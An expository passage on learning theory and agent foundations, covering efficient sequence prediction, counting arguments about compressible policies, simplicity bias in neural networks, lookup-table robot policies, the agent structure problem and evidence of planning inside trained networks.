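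One measure for which she finds an efficient method is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of rules that each join earlier pieces. For example, if X₁ is 01, X₂ is X₁X₁, and so on, twenty rules produce a sequence of about a million symbols. With m rules and n symbols, her predictor's mistakes and memory both grow at most in proportion to m log n, which is 20 × 20 = 400 here. She says such measures might be practical substitutes for the length of the shortest program, which no program can compute.

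There may be a trade-off between the range of patterns a predictor covers and its efficiency. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) introduces a measure that also captures repetition between regularly spaced symbols, such as every third one. Kosoy gives a polynomial-time predictor for this measure but found no useful limit on its memory use. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) uses a narrower measure, which allows a predictor that runs in nearly linear time with very little memory on highly structured sequences. She leaves open whether a better method could avoid the trade-off.

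Another line of work covers environments too complicated for the learner to describe completely, for instance because they contain other agents. In a robust bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses an option, and each hypothesis gives a set of possible probability distributions for the outcome of each option. In every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The learner's regret is how far its total reward falls short of what someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. In the experiments of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents that prepare for the worst in this way matched or outperformed ordinary Bayesian agents when most worlds were risky, but had substantially higher regret when the world was relatively safe.

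Kosoy had already shown that learners could achieve low regret in a large class of these problems, but not that they could do so efficiently. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a polynomial-time learner for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. Their first version had regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, which they improved to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. If constants are also ignored, this reduces regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

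A small change, such as replacing the ball of possible outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), can make finding the best option NP-hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known, but no efficient learner can achieve low regret.

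## Why real searches cover only compressible policies

Efficient learners search a small part of the space of all functions because searching the rest would take too long. Evolution and engineering leave out most functions for a simpler reason, which is that nothing could store them. The argument has five steps:

1. A store of N bits has 2^N possible contents, so a given machine with that store can follow at most 2^N policies.
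2. The number of functions grows so fast with the length of the history that almost all of them need far more than N bits.
3. Evolution, training and human design all produce a policy by filling some store, such as a genome, a network's weights or a program's text. They therefore choose among encoded policies.
4. Many encodings give the same behaviour, and some behaviours have far more encodings than others.
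5. A search over encodings therefore finds some behaviours much more easily than others.

The parts of this argument come from different papers. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) counts the 2^N neural networks that N binary weights can specify. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) notes that n yes-or-no inputs allow 2^(2^n) functions and that nearly all of these are complex. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing a network design or a programming language as choosing a class of policies. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Pérez, Louis and Camargo for the uneven spread of encodings. The first three steps of the argument hold for any machine, but the last two depend on the encoding and the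 search method.

### Thirty observations and a thousand bits

Suppose an agent receives 30 yes-or-no observations and then presses one of two buttons. It can have 2^30 histories, or 1,073,741,824, so a lookup table takes that many bits (134 megabytes), and there are 2^(2^30) policies. A 1,000-bit store can specify at most 2^1,000 of them, which is a proportion of

2^1,000 / 2^(2^30) = 2^(−1,073,740,824),

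or about one in 10^(323 million).

Accepting an approximation barely helps. If each of a table's 2^30 rows is filled in by a coin toss, the policy that a given 1,000-bit description specifies will match the table on about half the rows. The chance that it matches on more than a fraction ½ + t is at most e^(−2 × 2^30 × t²). Multiplying this bound by 2^1,000 to cover every description shows that the chance that any of them matches the table on more than 50.06% of rows is below 10^(−34).

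Much more storage makes room for only a few more observations, because each added yes-or-no observation doubles the size of a policy's lookup table. A human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, enough for a table covering 32 such observations but not 33. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights could hold a table for 43. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels contains 784, so neither could hold a table covering every such picture.

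Learning doesn't remove this limit. What an agent learns comes from its history, and a policy already specifies what the agent does after every history, so the description only has to cover the agent as it was at the start. Coin flips can take an agent past the limit, because each series of flips can give it a different function, but that function is random rather than chosen.

The missing policies are no great loss. Almost all of them respond to each history as if by the toss of a coin, and a designer would rarely want that. (Russell and Subramanian's feasible functions are fewer still, since they also have to deliver their actions on time.)

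### What counting leaves open

A policy stored in N bits has a description of at most N bits in the machine's own code, or N bits plus a constant in another language. This bound doesn't imply that a search will find a policy with an especially short description. Fewer than one in 500 of the texts that fill an N-bit store can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few shorter texts to give each one its own description. Even a short description may be unreadable, since a clear program can be scrambled with a short key and remain only slightly longer with the key and an unscrambling routine attached.

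Shortness also doesn't explain why a rule predicts well. The usual guarantee depends on how many rules the learner considers, whatever they look like. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* acknowledges that rules with shorter descriptions have tighter error bounds, but questions whether this has much to do with simplicity. For example, a learner could be restricted to 2^100 huge tables, filled in by coin tosses before any data is seen. It would have the same guarantee as a learner restricted to 100-bit programs, although almost none of the tables would have a short description in any ordinary language. The programs are a better choice only if the world tends to follow rules that short programs can express.

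### Some behaviours have more encodings

Suppose the fire-alarm controller has a five-bit store. Three bits select which detectors count, and two bits give a threshold from 0 to 3 in binary. The alarm sounds if the number of selected detectors reporting smoke is at least the threshold. The 32 settings produce only 14 of the 256 policies:

| Behaviour | Expected utility | Settings | Searches that end here |
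|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | −10.00 | 12 | 1 |
| Always sound | −9.90 | 8 | 2 |
| Follow one detector | −1.99 | 3 | 0 |
| Sound if either of two reports smoke | −1.98 | 3 | 20 |
| Sound if both of two report smoke | −2.00 | 3 | 0 |
| Sound on any report | −2.69 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority voting | −0.56 | 1 | 9 |
| Sound only if all three report smoke | −2.72 | 1 | 0 |

A setting picked at random gives a useless alarm, always silent or always sounding, 20 times in 32. The last column shows the results of a hill-climbing search started once from each setting. At each step, the search flips the bit that raises expected utility most, and it stops when no flip raises it. It nearly always escapes from the useless alarms, but it finds majority voting only nine times. Twenty searches stop at a rule that uses two detectors, because flipping any one bit from there makes the alarm worse. The number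 of encodings each rule has affects where a search starts, but which rules it can reach from there depends on how the encodings are arranged.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports a larger count of the same kind for a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with zero. This one had seven yes-or-no inputs, with three bits for each weight and for the bias. The researchers went through all 2^24 settings, about 16.8 million, and counted how often each function came up. The two constant functions, "always 0" and "always 1", came from 1,228,729 of the settings, or 7%, although seven inputs allow 2^128 functions.

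In program text, the extra encodings often come from code that never runs. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* points out that adding 1,000 bits of dead code to a 1,000-bit program produces nearly 2^1,000 longer programs with the same output. The same happens in a store of fixed size. Suppose a policy needs 100 bits of a 1,000-bit store, and another 10 bits mark the rest as junk. The remaining 890 bits can take 2^890 forms, so the policy has 2^890/2^1,000 = 2^(−110) of all encodings. A policy that needs 500 bits has only 2^(−510) of them.

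But there may be 2^100 policies that need 100 bits and 2^500 that need 500, and each group as a whole has a share of about 2^(−10) of the texts. A random text is therefore far more likely to encode any particular simple policy than any particular complex one, but about equally likely to encode some policy from either group. This bias is very different from a preference for the shortest program.

### Simplicity bias in neural networks

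Mingard and colleagues found nearly the same balance in neural networks. They gave random weights to a ten-layer network with seven yes-or-no inputs 100 million times, and recorded which of the 2^128 possible functions it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how well its 128 outputs compressed. With moderate weights, a function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity, roughly as fast as the number of functions grew, so all levels of complexity were about equally likely.

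The researchers weakened this bias by drawing the weights from a range eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but most random networks now computed complex ones. To test the effect on learning, they trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data perfectly did no better than chance.

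This is good evidence that the bias contributes to learning, because the experiment varied the bias and kept the network's design the same. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), concludes that the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions, and that networks succeed because of both this bias and the structure in real data. However, a problem with seven inputs is very small, and compressing a list of outputs is only a proxy for finding the shortest program.

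*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects more generally that newer explanations of this kind have no proof that simplicity leads to good generalization. Classical learning theory has such a proof, but it concerns the simplicity of whole classes of models, while the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models.

There is something close to a proof for a learner that guesses weights at random until it fits the data. Pakman and colleagues summarize the reasoning, which comes from 2024 papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. If random weights compute the target function with probability p, the learner needs at most 1/p guesses on average. It therefore tries about 1/p functions, and needs about as many examples as a learner choosing from a class of that many functions. Simple targets have a large p, so they need few examples.

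Real networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so the question is how much this differs from guessing. Pakman and colleagues compared the two for networks with binary weights. The smallest network had 75,958 of them, so nobody could list its 2^75,958 settings. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how accurate the typical setting is among those that fit every training example. For handwritten digits, where blind guessing scores 10%, the smallest network had these accuracies on new images:

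| Training images | Typical setting that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. It also generally narrowed in the other networks and on pictures of clothing, though not at every step. The number of settings therefore explains much of what these networks learn, but gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own, especially when data is scarce. These networks are tiny by current standards and, unlike ordinary networks, have binary weights.

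### Two programs for one function

A search over encodings can also favour one program over another that computes the same function. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study an idealized learner that looks for a Turing machine to explain a set of examples. A universal machine reads the candidate's code from a tape and misreads each symbol with some probability. The learner searches the space of these noisy codes, in which ordinary programs are the points with no misreading. It uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each region of the space, so the region around a program gets more probability if the noisy versions in it also fit the data.

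Suppose the universal machine misreads one symbol with a small probability ε. If a single misreading ruins the answer, the chance of a wrong answer is about ε. In Murfet and Troiani's model the average loss per example grows with the square of that chance, so after n examples the support from this neighbourhood is roughly

∫ e^(−nε²) dε, which is proportional to n^(−1/2).

If it takes two misreadings to produce a wrong answer, the chance of a wrong answer is about ε², the loss grows as ε⁴, and the support is proportional to n^(−1/4). After 10,000 examples, the support is about 1/100 for the program that fails after one misreading and about 1/10 for the program that fails only after two, although both give the same answers when there are no misreadings.

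In general, the support for a program shrinks as n^(−λ), where λ is the program's local learning coefficient. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) shows that the length of a program's shortest description limits how large λ can be, so support for short programs shrinks slowly. But support for a longer program that corrects its own errors may shrink just as slowly or even more slowly.

Murfet and Troiani also analyze a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Its code can go wrong in 30 independent directions, but to second order, only four of these affect the output. One of the four corresponds to the instruction that keeps the machine in its accepting state when it reads an A, the step one would expect to matter most.

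This applies to a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly and has plenty of data. With less data, a wrong program with a low λ can have a higher posterior probability than a correct one, and *Geometry of Program Synthesis* suggests this as a reason program searches get stuck. The values of λ also depend on the choice of universal machine. Whether gradient descent favors similar programs is a separate empirical question.

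### Searching program text

Some researchers search for policies written as programs. In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) searched for programs of at most 45 symbols to control Karel the Robot, which moves around a simple grid world and picks up markers. The language has fewer than 64 symbols, so any such program fits in 270 bits. The robot can sense whether the way is clear in front, to the left and to the right, and whether it is standing on a marker, which gives 16 possible observations. A table with an entry for every sequence of one or two observations would need 16 + 256 = 272 entries.

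Earlier systems trained a neural network to turn programs into lists of numbers and back, placing programs that behave alike close together, and then searched among the lists. Carvalho and colleagues searched the program text directly. Their hill climber made 250 random variants of a program, moved to a better version if it found one, and otherwise started again from a new program. It could test up to a million programs. Over 32 runs on each of ten tasks, it matched or beat every method that searched the lists. In a task where a robot has to find a marker that unlocks a second room, it averaged 0.84, while the others all got 0.5, the score for unlocking the room without reaching the goal inside.

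The researchers confirmed that lists of numbers for better policies existed in this task, so the earlier methods had failed to find them. They also started the same hill climber from 10,000 random points in each space. At every target score, the hill climber was at least as likely to succeed with text as with lists of numbers, and often much more likely. As with the five-bit alarm, the result of a search depends both on which policies have encodings and on which encodings are neighbours.

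Advocates of such programs often claim that they handle unfamiliar situations better than neural networks do. Rajabpour and colleagues revisited the experiments in four papers behind this claim and found that the comparison had often put the networks at a disadvantage. In Karel, the programs sensed only the squares around the robot, while some of the networks received the whole grid. The researchers gave a simple network the same local view plus its own last action. After training on grids of at most 12 by 12 squares, it scored perfectly on 100-by-100 grids in four of five tasks. The earlier programs did so in two.

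In a car-racing simulator, the networks had crashed on new tracks because they had learned to drive too fast. With a reward that put less weight on speed, 13 of 30 networks learned the easier training track, and about 70% of those could also drive on each of two new tracks. Only a parking task remained difficult for both networks and programs. Two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks solved all 100 test cases, but the networks had a slightly higher average success rate, 18% against 16%. The program format therefore explains less of the earlier results than it seemed to. The programs did well largely because they used few inputs and drove slowly.

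The same researchers designed a maze with few walls, where the agent has to remember which squares it has visited. They used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly proposes new versions of a program and a test scores each one. With the open model Qwen 2.5-Coder, FunSearch wrote a breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This standard algorithm explores outwards from the start and keeps a queue of squares to visit next. The program scored perfectly on 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes, while a neural network with memory averaged about 0.1 on both. The comparison is based on a single run of FunSearch, and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

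Using a language model to propose programs changes the search in a way we can't predict by counting. The model was trained on a great deal of human code, so it proposes programs like those people write, and breadth-first search is common among them. A search that uses the model is likely to produce readable programs, but only because its proposals are modeled on human code.

### Policies that work like lookup tables

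Training can also produce something close to a lookup table. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to pick up a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in different places. A diffusion policy is a network that produces a robot's movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. When the cup stood between the positions in two demonstrations, the network almost exactly replayed one of the nearest demonstrations. If it had learned a general rule, it would have reached for a point between them. It also replayed a demonstration when shown a picture of a cat or a dog.

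They then built an actual lookup table. A small network finds the stored image closest to the current one, and the robot replays the movements stored with it. On familiar cup positions, the table did as well as the diffusion policy. It took up 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes and chose movements about 300 times as fast.

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tried something similar on a standard set of 40 simulated tasks. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations in a lookup table. At each step, their robot found the 13 most similar moments and blended the movements that had followed them. This succeeded 91.7% of the time without training a policy, while nine trained models scored between 71.9% and 97.7%. When the researchers changed details such as the camera angle or the layout, the table's score fell to 82.4%, which was the smallest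 drop and still beat seven of the nine models. The trained models' movements also tended to be closer to some stored demonstration than new human demonstrations were. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule, though these results don't prove that the trained models work as lookup tables internally.

These results are consistent with the counting argument, because a table of 137,000 moments is tiny compared with a table of every possible camera image, and a few lines of code can extend it to all other images with the rule "do what worked in the most similar case". But they do contradict the idea that training finds the shortest description, since the diffusion policy used over a hundred times as much memory as a table with much the same behaviour.

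The amount of data probably matters. In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained a network with 9.5 million weights to produce points on the outline of a star. With 20 examples, the network reproduced those 20 points, but with 100,000 it learned the whole outline. All their robot experiments were small, and they suggest that diffusion policies may start to generalize in the same way with far more demonstrations.

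### Short programs and fast programs

Even a search that favoured simplicity might not favour short programs, because simplicity can be measured in more than one way. Many training methods penalize large weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small already strongly favours functions with short programs. It also cites Jacot's 2025 proof that the size of a network's weights is equivalent to the size of a binary circuit. A program can be much shorter than a circuit for the same function, because a loop that runs a million times takes one line of a program, while a circuit without loops needs a copy of its parts for every pass.

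A robot that has to find its way around a grid of 100 by 100 squares can search for a route or look up each move in a table. Breadth-first search takes a few hundred bytes of code and works on any map, but it may have to examine all 10,000 squares for each new destination. A table of the best next move takes two bits for each square and destination, or 2.5 kilobytes for one destination and 25 megabytes for all of them. The robot can look up a move immediately, but the table works on only one map. If speed counts towards the score, the table is better for a robot that crosses the same warehouse all day, but search is better if the robot gets a new map every hour.

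## What compression implies about how an agent works inside

A robot that looks up its moves in a table and a robot that searches for a route may cross a warehouse in exactly the same way. If storage limits exclude the lookup table, the remaining agents' programs must be short, so each agent's choices cannot all be independent of one another. Concluding that these agents contain a model of their world, or that they search through possible plans, requires further assumptions about the range of tasks, the time available or how training works.

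### Choices that change together

Pollett (2022) compares a table-driven agent with a short program for a robot vacuum cleaner that has two locations, A and B. The program has three rules: if the current location is dirty, suck; otherwise go right from A; otherwise go left from B. The cleaner can receive four different observations, so a table covering every sequence of up to ten has

4 + 16 + … + 4^10 = 1,398,100

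entries. Anyone can change one entry of the table and leave the rest alone. But changing the program's first rule from "suck" to "go right" alters the 699,050 entries in which the latest observation is dirt.

To change a single entry, the program needs an exception that picks out one sequence. Specifying a sequence of ten observations takes 20 bits, plus instructions for remembering and comparing them. Exceptions with short descriptions, such as "ten dirty observations in a row at A", take less room. A length limit therefore restricts how many arbitrary exceptions an agent can have, but may still allow a few rare and important ones.

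A very small store may not have room for even one exception. The five-bit fire-alarm controller cannot implement any policy that differs from majority voting in exactly one row. Flipping one bit of the majority-voting setting changes two, three or four rows, depending on the bit.

A theory that evaluates one output at a time, as UDT1 does, can miss a better policy that requires changing several outputs together. With the insurer's fee for any alarm that ignores a report of smoke, majority voting scores −3.56. Sounding the alarm when only A reports smoke, and changing nothing else, lowers the score to −4.27, because there are more false alarms and the fee remains. Every other change to a single row also lowers the score, so a search over single rows gets stuck at majority voting. Reducing the threshold from two reports to one changes three rows together, which removes the fee and raises the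 score to −2.69. This is the best policy, and a search over thresholds finds it.

Links can also do harm. If Dai's two copies have no room for a rule that reads their input, they always output the same letter and earn nothing. An agent whose theory holds the other copy's output fixed at A would still expect $20 from outputting B, although no available program can earn it. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to compare programs it could have had.

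Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calculates what an agent loses by treating different histories alike. Suppose it bets on whether an event will happen, and the event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another, equally likely history. If its memory can't distinguish the two, it wins half its bets on average, however it chooses, instead of 90%. One more bit of memory would fix this. In other cases, randomizing can help. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes two places that look the same but require different actions. A deterministic agent without memory never gets past both, but one that acts at random eventually does.

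### Predictors that know the program's form

A predictor who knows only that the alarm controller follows some function has to test all eight rows to be sure which function it is. If he knows the five-bit form, four tests are enough to identify majority voting. In those tests, the alarm stays silent when only A reports smoke and when only B does, and it sounds when A and B both do and when B and C both do.

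A predictor can learn a good deal from even one choice. Suppose he sees an agent refuse a request and considers two programs that would explain it. One always refuses, and the other is 30 bits longer because it refuses only after this particular history. If he weights programs by 2^(−length), he considers the first about a billion times as likely. The agent's choice in one situation then affects how he expects it to behave in many others, so policy-dependent problems can arise without anyone reading source code.

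Even a predictor who knows the form of the agent's program may have too many candidates to search, and a short program can run for longer than the predictor can simulate, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. A short program's choices are linked, but a predictor with limited time also needs the program to be fast or easy to reason about.

### The agent structure problem

A large enough lookup table can match any behaviour over a finite number of steps, so behaviour alone can't show that a system plans or has a model of its world. The agent structure problem asks when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces its origin in agent foundations to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. John Wentworth developed it in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress.

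Alex Altair outlines a possible theorem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. His working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results. He would run every policy in a wide class of environments and keep those that meet two conditions:

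- After t steps, the policy's performance is close to ideal.
- The policy's program has at most n bits.

The size of a lookup table grows exponentially with t, so it eventually exceeds any fixed size limit n. The limit must still be large enough to allow an agent, since otherwise no policy performs well. A limit on running time couldn't replace it, because even a very large table can run quickly. The hope is to prove that the policies that fit within the size limit and perform well enough have at least a certain degree of agent structure, and that this degree rises as t grows and the required performance gets closer to ideal.

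The environments also have to vary enough, because a robot can get through every maze without loops by following the left-hand wall, which takes no planning. Altair says his outline isn't yet a conjecture because he hasn't defined the degree of structure. He says he would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. Some versions of the question also count structure in a system's history, since filling in a table that behaves like an agent may have required an agent.

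### Ruling out lookup tables

Alfred Harwood works out part of the problem in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. If a black box gives D correct answers, and all the inputs and outputs are different, a table of them has 2D entries. Even with the best possible code, it needs at least

2D × log₂(2D)

bits. If the program in the box has 10,000 bits, 502 correct answers are therefore enough to show that it isn't just a table.

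The program may still be far from computing the intended function. It could also mix calculation with a lookup table, for example by dividing the input by N and looking up the answer for the remainder. Readers of Harwood's post pointed out that most real programs are mixtures of this kind, and that only the number of different outputs gives a reliable lower limit on the size of such a table. An agent with two buttons has only two outputs, so we can learn almost nothing about it from this limit.

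In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, Winter Cross proves a result about policies that are finite automata and face a series of ever larger environments with more and more goals. A lookup table covers finitely many cases and uses a default action for all others, so as the environments grow, its total success can grow no faster than that of always taking the default action. Any policy whose success grows faster than that of always taking any single action must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton can do that only if it has at least two separate loops.

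Cross describes this as far from agent structure. The vacuum cleaner's program also has loops, because any number of further dirty observations leads to "suck". Yet it neither predicts nor plans. The theorem relies on finite memory and an ever-growing range of tasks. Without that range, a short program would not be enough, since a policy that always takes the same action is about as short as a policy can be.

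### Recovering a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Every state can be reached from every other. A world model is an approximation of those probabilities. The agent's policy takes a history and a goal, which may be a long sequence of steps or a choice between such sequences.

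Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a robot gets through a heavy door when it pushes. She gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press the left button first, then get through on at most k of the next 100 pushes.
- Press the right button first, then get through on more than k of them.

A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. If a push works 30% of the time, the robot should press the right-hand button for every k up to 29 and the left-hand button from 30 onwards. The researcher can find the probability by watching where the robot switches, without opening the robot or trying the door.

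The theorem also covers imperfect agents. Let P be the true probability, and suppose that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to n steps. The error in the estimate is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The goal above has 201 steps, counting the button, the 100 pushes and their 100 results. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered accurate models on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

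Cifuentes extends the result to agents that randomize or can't fully observe their state, and shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, if a robot prefers three failed pushes in a row to one successful push, but prefers one successful push to four failures in a row, the probability that a push succeeds must lie between 0.276 and 0.318.

Nayebi assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a set of bets. A simple yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent acts as if an event is more likely than not. Ten comparisons of the event with lotteries of known probability, made without a mistake, determine its probability to within a typical error of 0.05. Nayebi also proves that successful agents must remember any difference between histories that calls for opposite, confident bets. If two agents remember only such differences, their memory states match one to one. This match follows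 from compressing memory, but it depends on both agents facing the same tasks.

A narrow agent needs much less information. Richens and colleagues show that the policy of an optimal agent that cares only about its next state places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent with one fixed reward function. If every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely, the optimal policy contains exactly

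(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, that is 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

If every lookup table is equally likely to be the optimal policy, then in most environments the best policy can't be compressed. With 1,000 states and two actions, the table is 1,000 bits long, and fewer than one in 2^99 environments has an optimal policy that a program of 900 bits or less can produce. The case for compressed agents therefore assumes that the world has regularities a short program can use.

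### The function or the program?

The recovery procedure uses only the agent's answers, so it must give the same result for any two programs that compute the same function. It would recover a model even from a giant table of answers to every goal, though nothing in the table simulates the world or makes a plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use". *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which recovers a causal model from an agent that adapts well to changes in its environment.

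Limiting the program's length adds a constraint, because the length needed for a fully general optimal policy depends on how long a description the environment model needs. Suppose the environment's probabilities are round numbers, so that a close enough estimate identifies them exactly. A program for such a policy, combined with the recovery procedure, then produces the model, and the model combined with a planner produces such a policy. If the model's shortest description has 2,000 bits, the recovery procedure 300 and the planner 500, the shortest program for such a policy has at least 1,700 bits (2,000 − 300) and at most 2,500 (2,000 + 500).

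A fully general agent's program therefore can't be much shorter than a description of its world, and a world model with a planner attached is close to the shortest design. But other programs of similar length may mix the model and planner or scramble them beyond recognition. The argument also applies only to agents that can pursue a huge variety of goals. For an agent with only a few goals, a list of instructions may be shorter than any world model.

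To find out how a particular program works, researchers have to look inside it. They usually train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some fact about the world from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network behaves as though the fact had changed. Unlike the recovery procedure, this method can distinguish two networks with the same outputs.

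### Is search the shortest way to behave well?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument for inner search in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They called a trained system a "mesa-optimizer" if it searches for actions that score well on some objective. They argued that training tends to favour simple systems, and that a search procedure is a compact way to store a complicated policy. It needs only an objective and a method of finding good actions, and can work out the details when it runs. The argument is stronger when tasks are more varied, because stored answers take up more room while the search procedure stays the same length.

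This is often true of length. The warehouse robot's search program, for instance, is far shorter than its full table of moves. But the shortest planner usually tries every plan, and with ten actions and 20 steps there are 10^20 plans, far too many to try before each move. Faster planners use shortcuts, many of which make the program longer. Hubinger and colleagues recognized that penalizing running time would favour working out good responses during training and storing them. So when speed counts as well as length, the best design may be a limited search guided by stored heuristics, or no search at all.

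Even if a search procedure would be shorter, training may not find it, because gradient descent adjusts weights in small steps and doesn't compare programs by length. The diffusion policy that replayed its nearest demonstration, for example, was far larger than a table that did much the same thing.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as search. On a narrow definition, a program searches only if it generates many candidate plans and scores them. Human experts do little of this, and spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. A broader definition covers any general method that takes a description of a problem and returns a good solution. Richens and colleagues' theorem makes search in the broad sense more plausible for very general agents, but it is no reason to expect a program to generate and score candidates.

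### Planning inside trained networks

Some trained networks plan. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model or search procedure. The researchers used probes on its internal activity to read the routes it planned to take and the directions in which it would push the boxes. When they changed that activity to represent a different route, the network tended to follow the new one. Its plans improved over several rounds of internal computation, in a way that resembled searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. Extra computation before moving also helped it solve more puzzles.

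This is strong evidence of inner planning, since the researchers changed the plans and saw the behaviour change. It is weaker evidence that compression caused the planning. Sokoban rewards looking ahead, the levels varied, and the network could run the same layers several times before each move, so the planning may have had other causes. The researchers also didn't compare the network's length with that of other networks that played equally well.

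Language models also plan in at least some cases. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often picked a possible last word for the second line before starting it. Suppressing the internal feature for "rabbit" made the model end the line with a different rhyme. Choosing a word in advance is a form of planning, but it doesn't require a search procedure that would work on any problem.

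*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar mixture more widely. Language models have internal representations of things like geography, the state of a board game and the beliefs of characters in a story, and in some cases researchers have shown that the models use them. In other areas, the representations are incoherent and the models rely on patchy heuristics. Human text covers the world unevenly, and surface statistics are sometimes enough to do well in training. So the variety and difficulty of the training tasks seem to affect which structures appear, as the theorems suggest.

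The book also suggests that structured prompts work by connecting a model's existing representations to its behaviour, and that agents that run a model in a loop could supply this structure themselves. If so, some of an agent's planning happens in the loop, and studying only the network's internal activity would miss it.
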